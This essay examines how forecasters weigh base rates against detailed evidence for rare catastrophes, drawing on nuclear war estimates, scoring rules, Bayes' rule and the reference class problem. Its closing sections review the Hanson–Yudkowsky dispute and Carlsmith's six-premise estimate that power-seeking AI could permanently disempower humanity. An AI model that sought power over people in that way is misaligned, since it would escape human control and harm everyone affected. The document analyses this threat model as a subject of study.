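# Broad structural arguments and detailed domain evidence in forecasting rare, high-stakes events

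## The two kinds of evidence and why rare events make the choice hard

Forecasters of rare, high-stakes events try to estimate the probability of outcomes that have seldom or never happened, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a disaster from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They can use structural arguments, which draw on broad features of the situation (a historical frequency, a general causal law, a long trend) and leave out the details of the case. They can also use detailed domain evidence, which consists of facts specific to the case, such as test results, design data or reports of local events. Finding or interpreting these facts usually takes subject knowledge. The two kinds of evidence often lead to different probabilities, and people who study forecasting disagree about which deserves more trust.

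### A nuclear detonation within ten years

Suppose that in October 2026 someone wants the probability that a nuclear weapon will explode in war within the next ten years. The only wartime nuclear explosions were at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, 81 years earlier. Treating the bombings as one event in 81 years gives a probability of about 1.2% a year, or 12% over ten years. Counting the two cities separately raises the ten-year figure to 22%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that practised forecasters disagreed about the count in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. Some counted one event or two, while others counted none because they thought the Second World War too exceptional to include.

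With a count of zero, the forecaster needs a rule for things that have not happened. The best known is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of the event in the next year at 1/(N + 2) after N years without it. For N = 81 that is 1/83, again about 1.2%. The chance of getting through ten more years is 82/83 × 83/84 × … × 91/92, which simplifies to 82/92 and leaves an 11% chance of a detonation. The rule has an awkward starting point, since at N = 0 it gives even odds of the event in the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes taking the starting value from related history, such as how often the two most powerful countries have gone to all-out war. If such wars began once in fifty years (an invented figure), the ten-year chance of a detonation would drop to about 7%.

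The detailed evidence includes an estimate that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, from *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) summary of its yearbook. About 4,012 of them were on missiles or with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Fighting had broken out between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported in *Рекорд за 9 років* that the Russian-American treaty on strategic arms had expired in February 2026 without an extension, and that Russia's deployed warheads had risen from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796.

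To get a probability from these facts, a forecaster has to imagine how a war might start, estimate how likely each path is and add up the results. The participants in the 2022 tournament did a good deal of this, and the path they mentioned most was Russian use of a nuclear weapon after a defeat in Ukraine. They also answered a question close to the one above, whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by the end of 2030. The superforecasters among them gave a median of 4%. (Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.) The domain experts, whom organisers chose for professional knowledge of the subject and not for a forecasting record, gave 4.5%, though only four of them answered. Over ten years instead of eight, these figures come to about 5%. They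 don't reflect detail alone, since the same people had also looked at base rates. Still, they are lower than the bare historical count gives, which shows that forecasts that consider detail aren't always higher than those based on history alone.

Estimates from the two approaches also change at different speeds. In late 2025, *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) asked 447 strategists and foresight practitioners whether a state or terrorist group would use nuclear weapons in the coming decade. 22% expected it, down from 48% a year earlier. (These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent had put the chance at 30%, none would have expected use.) By comparison, one more year without nuclear use lowers the ten-year estimate from Laplace's rule from 11.0% to 10.9%. The practitioners may have judged that the world had really become that much safer, or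 they may have been reacting to the news, and the swing alone doesn't show which.

Few people use only one approach. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence, expert views and forecasters' predictions to estimate the chance of nuclear war at about 1.1% each year, or roughly 10% over a decade.

### Base rates and the outside view

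The historical half of the example rests on a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. The class might be all years since 1945, all crises between nuclear powers, or all wars between leading states, and people disagree about which to use. It can also be unclear whether a particular case belongs in the class. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) questions whether we can learn much about the present from 1945, because Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed and so the United States could not have coerced it by threatening to use them.

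The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the wider idea in 1979. The outside view is forecasting from the record of similar cases, and the inside view is forecasting from the particulars of the case at hand. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members, including a curriculum expert, guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, but he had not connected this record with his own guess. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

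In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this story "surely a fluke", though people tell the story as if it proved something. He argues for the outside view on the general ground that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. He also treats the base rate as a starting point. To guess a woman's height, for example, one starts with the average for women in her city, then adjusts on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

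Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers skip the first step because they tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, so their predictions stay anchored on plans and scenarios. Flyvbjerg turned the remedy into a procedure in which the forecaster finds a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. The errors to be corrected were large, averaging 44.7% in cost forecasts for rail projects and 20.4% in those for roads, with no improvement over seventy years.

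The case for the outside view is strong for railways and bridges, where hundreds of finished projects exist. But the errors it corrects there come from people's optimism about their own plans and their habit of skewing figures to win approval. Someone forecasting a nuclear war has no such plan to promote, and may overestimate or underestimate the risk. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a method based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. This limitation hardly matters for most building projects, but it is nearly all of the difficulty in forecasting rare, high-stakes events.

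### Three distinctions that people merge

"Outside view" is now used more broadly than it was originally, as *Inside Outside View*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges. The term can loosely mean any broad argument, or whatever a sensible non-specialist would think. This loose use obscures at least three separate distinctions.

Reasons for a forecast can differ in three largely independent ways. A reason can be broad or detailed, depending on how much it uses the particulars of the case. It can rest on a frequency (a count of past cases) or on a theory about what causes what. And it can come from a generalist or an expert.

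Consider two sentences: "technology has never killed everyone" and "more capable species displace less capable ones". Both are broad, and neither mentions any particular machine. The sentence about technology reports a frequency (zero, so far) and sounds reassuring. The sentence about species states a general causal law and sounds alarming, and both turn up in arguments about AI. So "structural" cannot mean "sceptical". Nor can it mean "outside view" in Kahneman's sense, since an argument from a causal law need not count any cases at all. Nuclear forecasting supplies examples for every combination of breadth and type of reasoning:

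| | Frequency | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | One war with nuclear use since 1945 | Deterrence works, because most governments act rationally |
| Detailed | A catalogue of false alarms and close calls, with how each ended | A climate model of the soot from one specified nuclear exchange |

Detailed evidence about a case still involves guesswork. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some tournament participants listed the Cold War's near misses and estimated the chance that each would have ended in war. They had to decide which incidents qualified and how dangerous the average one was, and they suspected that governments were still keeping some incidents secret. One team remarked that adjusting a base rate of zero for near misses "is going to end up being very subjective". Climate models of nuclear war also depend on the modeller's assumptions about the number, type, location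 and season of the explosions.

Expertise does not match the other two distinctions either. The superforecasters of 2022 were generalists, but they reasoned in detail about Ukraine, scenario by scenario. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, and the less worried participants often appealed to the long record of deterrence, one of the broadest arguments on the subject. Specialist knowledge also does not always change the forecast. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, the median estimate of the chance of nuclear use in combat within fifty years was 29% among 11 nuclear experts and 30% among 23 non-experts. The result of a contest between generalists and experts is therefore weak evidence about which kind of argument predicts better, unless someone also recorded what each group based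 its forecasts on.

### Grading a probability

Comparing how well the two kinds of evidence predict requires a way to score forecasts. One measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them. Calibration alone shows little skill, because someone can achieve it by announcing the local average every day without knowing anything specific about tomorrow's weather.

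Under both the Brier score and the log score, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does, and lower scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same 20% forecast scores −0.22 if the event does not happen and −1.61 if it does, and scores nearer to zero are better.

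In 2005 the Lugar Survey, which Williams and colleagues summarise, asked 79 security and non-proliferation experts for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their median answer was 20%, and no attack happened. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04, while a forecast of 2% would have scored 0.0004, where lower is better. The gap is only weak evidence that 2% was the better estimate, because events with a true probability of 20% fail to happen four times out of five, so a decade without an attack was the likely outcome under either forecast.

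### Why rare outcomes are special

If one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0009, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in any tournament. How strongly the outcome favors one forecaster over the other depends on its likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the outcome is if one is right than if the other is. Here the ratio is 0.999 to 0.97, or 1.03, so an observer who began with equal trust in both would end with 50.7% on the forecaster who gave the lower probability. It would take about a hundred comparable and independent questions before a run without disasters counted heavily against the 3% forecaster, who would expect such a run only about one time in twenty. Nuclear crises are too rare to provide that many questions, and they are not independent of one another.

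If the disaster happens, the choice of scoring rule matters. Forecasts of 0.1% and 3% then get Brier scores of 0.998 and 0.941, which are almost equally bad, but log scores of −6.9 and −3.5. The log rule treats the difference between the two forecasts as large, which seems right for decisions about catastrophe.

Past cases help little with the choice. CNN (2022), analyzing the nuclear danger from Russia's war in Ukraine, observed that forecasters often begin with a base rate, but that the base rate of nuclear war is zero and the risk obviously is not. When there are too few past cases to set a base rate, the estimate depends on assumptions, and one tournament team found that using different base rates changed its estimates by a factor of ten or more. Model uncertainty, the chance that the argument behind a probability is wrong, can then easily exceed the probability itself.

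Yet the difference matters a great deal. If a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people, a probability of 0.1% corresponds to at least 800,000 expected deaths, and 3% to at least 24 million. Williams and colleagues used a lower threshold, 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons before 2045, and got a median probability of 5% from experts and 1% from superforecasters. The two groups gave similar estimates of how much a bundle of six policies would reduce the risk, with experts expecting a cut of 50% and superforecasters 42%. But that is a reduction of 2.5 percentage points on the experts' figures and only about 0.4 on the superforecasters', roughly a sixfold difference. Almost all of that gap comes from the groups' estimates of the initial risk, which nobody can check before 2045.

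People can sooner check nearer questions that bear on the distant one. A question is a crux for someone if its answer would change that person's probability for the more distant outcome. The experts in the same survey gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a median chance of 25%, and said that it would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. On those figures, an invasion would raise the forecast from 5% to 10%, and its absence would lower it to 3.3%. The value of information of the Taiwan question is the expected size of the change, which is 2.5 percentage points. The median participant estimated that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but the experts gave it only a 5% chance, so the value of information is about one point. These calculations mix medians from different people and are only a sketch, but they show how a forecaster can learn more from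 a question about a likelier and less dreadful event.

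## What probability theory says about weighing the two

In principle a forecaster does not have to choose between a historical frequency and the facts of the case, because Bayes' rule combines them. In its odds form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of the disaster before anyone looks at the details, and a base rate can supply them. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which represents the detailed evidence, gives the posterior odds.

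### How far one detail can move a base rate

Suppose that one crisis in 1,000 ends in disaster, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of the crises that do and in 5% of the others. The prior odds of disaster are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16, so a crisis with the sign has odds of 16 to 999, or a probability of about 1.6%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100,000 crises, 100 end in disaster and 80 of those show the sign, but so do 4,995 of the other 99,900, and 80 out of 5,075 is about 1.6%. If the sign is absent, the probability drops to about 0.02%.

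Evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to raise a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to even odds. A warning sign that appears in 80% of the crises that end in disaster would reach that ratio only if it appeared in no more than about one in 1,250 harmless crises. To establish such a low false-alarm rate from records alone, at the usual 95% confidence, analysts would need about 3,700 harmless crises without a single false alarm, far more than any archive of nuclear crises contains.

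Several weaker signs can together raise the probability as much as one strong sign. Two independent signs with a ratio of 16 each bring the probability to 20%, and three bring it to 80%. But independence is a strong assumption. Troop movements, hostile speeches and broken-off talks tend to occur together because they have a common cause, and a second sign that nearly always accompanies the first adds almost no evidence.

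Probability theory sets no general limit on how far detailed evidence can shift the odds, though. A newspaper report of the winning lottery numbers overcomes prior odds of millions to one against that combination, because newspapers very rarely print that particular combination by mistake. Readers know enough about how such reports are produced to trust a huge likelihood ratio without having counted thousands of cases. People seldom understand the evidence about a rare disaster that well.

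Errors in the base rate also carry through to the final probability. With the same warning sign, a base rate of 1 in 100 leads to 14%, and one of 1 in 10,000 leads to 0.16%. Two forecasters who agree completely about the details can therefore reach probabilities that differ by a factor of about ninety.

### Why a crude rule can beat a detailed model

Bayes' rule takes the likelihood ratio as known. In practice forecasters have to estimate it, along with everything else in their model, and with few past events the estimates are poor. Statisticians analyse this problem by splitting prediction error into parts, a decomposition that Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use in *Homo Heuristicus* to explain why simple rules often predict well:

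total error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we fit the same kind of model to many samples from one source, bias is the gap between the average fitted model and the truth. Variance is how much the fitted models differ from one another because of chance differences between the samples. Noise is the part that no model could predict. A flexible model can take almost any shape, so its bias is low, but it also fits the chance features of its sample.

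Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to samples of 30 days from London's temperatures in 2000. Higher-degree polynomials, which can bend more often, fit the 30 days more closely. A polynomial of degree 4 best predicted the temperatures on the other days, and lower and higher degrees both did worse. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true pattern.

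Equal weights can also predict better than estimated ones when judging individual cases. Tallying counts the signs for and against, giving each equal weight, while multiple regression estimates the best weight for each sign from past data. Across 20 data sets, on tasks such as guessing which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, tallying predicted new cases better than regression did, although regression fitted the known cases better. A third method, which decides by the most valid sign that distinguishes the two options, predicted better still, using an average of only 2.4 signs compared with 7.7 for the other two. According to early research that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, tallying succeeds when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer cases for each sign, and when the signs overlap. Forecasts of wars and pandemics probably meet all three conditions.

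The broad rate's advantage can disappear as data on the narrower class accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a yearly rate of 1% across a broad class with a long record, but a true rate of 2% in the narrower class that fits the present case. Someone who uses the broad rate makes a squared error of 0.01², or 0.0001. Someone who counts events over n years in the narrow class makes an average squared error of 0.02 × 0.98/n, which falls below 0.0001 only after 196 years. If the true rate in the narrow class is 10%, the count becomes the more accurate estimate within 12 years. The broad rate therefore remains the better estimate for much longer when the case is only somewhat unusual than when it is very unusual, but people often disagree about how unusual the case is.

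A simple rule can also predict worse than a more laborious one because its variance is higher, even when it has no bias. This happened to the single-sign rule in one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's artificial environments, where a more laborious version of the rule predicted better.

None of this justifies ignoring the details of a case. Tallying uses as many facts about each school as regression does, and only skips the weighting. The same caution applies to a much-cited review by Green and Armstrong (2015), *Simple versus complex forecasting*, which collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers, and complex methods raised forecast error by 27% on average in the 25 with quantitative results. But Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, regardless of how many variables it has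 or how much work went into it. A model that domain experts build from their knowledge can therefore count as simple, and so can splitting a problem into parts. Green and Armstrong describe one study in which splitting improved forecasts of traffic accidents, but warn that it may not help when there are few data on each part. Bayesian methods count as complex because most people cannot follow them.

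Their review is therefore good evidence for preferring transparent reasoning to opaque statistics, but it is of little help in weighing broad evidence against detailed evidence. It also depends on the reviewers' own judgement of which methods were complex, and one team whose paper they reviewed disputed their reading of its results. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary on a related proposal that forecasters should "be conservative", accepts the idea for average situations but denies that any simple rule applies automatically. Rare disasters are hardly average situations. Researchers have also compared simple and complex models of armed conflict, which is a closer test for such events.

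### Estimating a rate from no events

Variance is worst when the event has never happened, so the observed frequency is zero. A Bayesian addresses this by treating the prior as imaginary data and adding it to the real record. If the prior is equivalent to a events in m years, the estimated annual frequency after N real years without an event is a/(m + N).

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary event in two imaginary years to the record, and after 80 event-free years it gives about 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys prior adds half an event in one year and gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. Statisticians like it because the answer stays the same whether they work with probabilities or with a transformation of them, such as odds. A forecaster who distrusts priors can instead ask how high the yearly probability could be and still leave a 5% chance of 80 quiet years. Solving (1 − p)^80 = 0.05 gives about 3.7%,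 which is an upper bound, not a best guess. Over a decade the three figures become 11%, 6% and 31%.

A stronger prior can outweigh the record. Someone might start with an estimate of one event in 1,000 years and be as sure of it as if they had watched for all 1,000. The 80 years without an event would then lower their estimate only slightly, from 0.1% a year to 1/1,080, or about 0.09%.

The choice of which years to count matters even more. Take a kind of disaster that has never happened, and suppose that it would come from a technology which people have used for ten years. The yearly probabilities are then:

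| Event-free years counted | Jeffreys prior | Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, since the technology came into use | 4.5% | 8.3% | 26% |
| 80, since the Second World War | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 300, since shortly before industrialisation | 0.17% | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 10,000, since farming began | 0.005% | 0.010% | 0.030% |

The answer changes by a factor of about six along a row and by a factor of more than 800 from the top row to the bottom, so the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys matters less than the choice of row.

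### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a problem for frequentism, which defines probability as frequency within a class, and many think it refutes that view. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also arises for rival accounts, including those that define probability as a physical tendency or a person's degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the probability a personal opinion. According to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), we still have to work out which objective considerations should constrain that opinion.

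The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic advice is to use the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. The bias-variance trade-off applies here again, since a narrower class gives an estimate with less bias and more variance. For a catastrophe without precedent, every narrow class contains few or no cases.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone who makes many individual predictions at once, but cannot solve it for any single prediction. An insurer can accept that limit because it makes many predictions, but someone forecasting one catastrophe has only the single case.

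A forecaster can hedge by spreading belief over several classes. With equal weight on the 10-year, 300-year and 10,000-year rows of the table, Laplace's rule gives 2.9% a year, nearly all of it from the 10-year row. If that row gets a weight of only 10% and the other two share the rest, the result is still about 1%. The result therefore depends mostly on the weight given to the most alarming class. Detailed evidence can help set the weights even when it is too thin to yield a probability of its own, because it may show that the case resembles one class more than another.

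### Hanson and Yudkowsky on machine intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, have long disagreed about whether machine intelligence has a usable reference class. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) claimed that it has none, and that there is therefore no outside view of when AI will arrive. He wrote that an outside view needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning that past cases are like repeated draws from one source. He argued that analogies do not qualify, because people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be.

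Hanson suggested a class anyway, made up of all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said nothing else was similar to it. One could check how often such events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what this class would show before he picked it, and asked why they should not use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson (2005) granted that selecting data by their likely effect produces bias. But he argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, and he pointed to the surprising success of simple linear models against human intuition.

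The success of simple linear models does not show that a reference class assembled from a few loose resemblances would beat careful thought about the case. Those models were shown to work on problems with many similar cases and known outcomes, where someone could check their predictions. They also use facts about each case.

Hanson also had a more specific class. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three phases of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each phase grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He wrote that this "weakly suggests" that a still faster phase might begin within a century. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* puts the most recent jump at about sixtyfold, from output doubling every 900 years to doubling every 15.

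Yudkowsky took this up in a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted the experiments behind the outside view. In one of them, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they remembered doing with similar work. Predicting from such a record is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He argued that nothing comparable connects the invention of farming to a machine that improves its own design.

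The post quotes doubling times for four phases, starting with animal brains: 34 million years, 230,000 years, 860 years and 15 years. These give three past accelerations, of about 150, 270 and 60 times. Applied to today's economy, they imply a new doubling time of three weeks to three months, and Yudkowsky reports Hanson's figure as one to two weeks. This wide range shows the variance problem of using only three data points, even if the reference class is the right one.

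He also described "reference class tennis". One critic had grouped the expected arrival of superhuman machines with beliefs in a coming new world, which had a supposed success rate of zero. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to play, he would group it with the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, because extrapolations from the past would have failed badly after both. Each class gives a different forecast, and each player can claim to have the outside view. Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes to weak, vague predictions, such as a qualitative speed-up without a date. In a discussion under *The Weak Inside View*, he contrasted this with Hanson's method of extending the same graph.

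In the comments on the conversation-halter post, Hanson objected that he had never tried to stop the argument and had engaged with Yudkowsky's case at length. He described inside and outside views as a continuum. Outside views use abstractions close to the surface, such as growth rates, while inside views use more internal ones, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and longer chains of inference. He proposed comparing how well such abstractions had served people who used them before. This seems fair, though a theory about something unprecedented will have little track record to compare.

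Both men used structural arguments. Hanson argued from a frequency and Yudkowsky from a theory about causes, and neither relied on test results or designs of an actual system. Both also expected something dramatic. We therefore cannot learn from their disagreement whether detailed evidence deserves more weight than broad evidence.

### Whether to drop the term

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recommends that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" because he thought they were causing trouble. He had praised the outside view in an earlier summary of the research on superforecasting, but had since heard people use the term for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to expert surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias by intuition, and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. One model of AI timelines appeared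 on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. His rough guess was that only 20% of uses involved a reference class.

His main complaint is that calling other methods "the outside view" gives them credibility that reference classes earned. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may have a dataset or may just find the idea strange, and the listener can't tell which. He wants people to name the method they are using. He did not object to most of the methods themselves, and wrote that every tool on his lists is appropriate in some situations.

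One reviewer of the post found the distinction too useful to give up. The reviewer argued that people also misuse the words "truth" and "entropy", and that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer wanted a milder rule, that people should consider what they mean and perhaps say it more precisely. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger version, and noted that others had found the slogan helpful. Another reader kept both terms to mark a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms, without assuming that either was more scientific.

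The milder rule is probably enough for ordinary conversation. Kokotajlo's stricter rule is more useful for learning which evidence predicts better, because a successful forecast labelled "outside view" might have relied on base rates, trend-following or deference to a crowd.

### How long scores take to settle a dispute

Outcomes could in theory decide between such forecasters. But a single non-event hardly separates the earlier forecasts of 0.1% and 3%, whose Brier scores then differ by only about 0.0009. The likelihood ratios of independent non-events multiply, so the number needed for evidence of 20 to 1 is

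n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.97) ≈ 102.

If one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 3% and another at 0.1%, an observer who starts out favouring the higher forecast by 20 to 1 would need about 100 non-events to reach even odds. With one independent question a year, that takes a century. If the forecasts are 0.3% and 0.01%, the observer would need about 1,030 non-events. A single disaster would favour the 3% forecast over the 0.1% forecast by 30 to 1, which cancels about 115 non-events.

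Telling the two forecasters apart by Brier score takes even longer. If 3% is correct, the better forecaster's expected advantage is about 0.0008 per question, while the difference between the two scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The two would have to answer about 550 independent questions before the average gap stood out clearly from chance, by two standard errors.

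Common events are far more informative than rare ones about which forecaster is right. If two forecasters give probabilities of 30% and 60% to each of a series of independent questions, and one of them is right, about 16 questions are enough on average to produce 20-to-1 evidence in that forecaster's favor. This helps with a dispute about catastrophe only if they disagree about these questions for the same reasons they disagree about the catastrophe.

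## Arguments with many steps and the chance that the argument is wrong

Scoring forecasts takes so long to settle a dispute about a rare catastrophe that people also have to judge the arguments behind the forecasts. Arguments about an unprecedented catastrophe usually rest on a causal theory, often set out as a chain of claims that must all be true. Multiplying the probabilities of these claims is easy, but the way someone divides the overall claim into steps can distort the result, and the whole argument may be wrong.

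### Carlsmith's six premises

The most closely reviewed chain of this kind about AI comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power over people will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach, whether or not it kills many people. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

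1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
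6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The third and fifth premises lower the figure most, and without them the product would be 32%. Detailed evidence would also be most useful on these two premises. Learning that the third premise was true would raise the estimate from 5.1% to 12.8%, and learning that it was false would rule out this route to catastrophe. On average, learning which was the case would change the estimate by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the sixth premise. No single test will settle the third premise, though, and a result that raised its probability from 40% to 50% would raise the total only to 6.4%.

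Products of this kind are very sensitive to their inputs. Six premises at 90% each have a joint probability of 53%, but at 80% each the figure is 26%. Someone who finds every step plausible can easily overlook how low the joint probability is, which is one reason many sceptics about AI risk distrust multi-step theories. Errors in the estimates also compound. If a forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 at each of six steps, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If the errors all go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 3.

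Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. The overall figures from twelve other reviewers varied far more, from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%.

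### What the superforecasters doubted

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, gave their estimates separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, where everyone could revise their forecasts until May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The table compares his probabilities with the superforecasters' medians.

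| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
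| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final medians imply a 42% chance that Carlsmith's first three premises are all true, twice his own estimate of 21%. But given those three premises, their medians imply only a 0.5% chance that the remaining three are true, while he put it at 25%. So they and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether people would prevent or contain the damage, and only a little about whether dangerous systems are possible. The sixth premise matters less to a forecaster, because Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics.

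Superforecasters who were AI experts were no more worried than the others. In the first round, the median overall estimate was 0.15% among the ten AI experts and 0.35% among the eight others who gave a clear number. The groups are too small for this difference to mean much, and the experts' estimates ranged from practically zero to 15%.

Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters', because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, reasoning that he had to because higher numbers from them would have made him more confident in it. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 through loss of control, if artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level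 abilities) existed by 2070. That forecast covers 130 more years and was not broken into a chain of premises, so we can't tell how much of the difference from 1% comes from the format.

### Whether splitting a claim distorts the answer

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of making something look unlikely by dividing it into stages. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a passage in which the first error he describes is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination, which Trump won. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chances at the later stages without considering how his view of Trump would change once Trump had got through the earlier ones.

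The error can be large. Suppose six steps are each 90% likely if a problem is hard and 10% likely if it is easy, and the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The true joint probability is 27%, because each step that holds is evidence that the problem is hard, which makes the later steps more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89%, and about 90% for the other three.

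Carlsmith knew of this problem and named two more. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the product. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false, which makes his figure a lower bound. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also warned that an argument with very few premises may just hide the things that have to go right or wrong.

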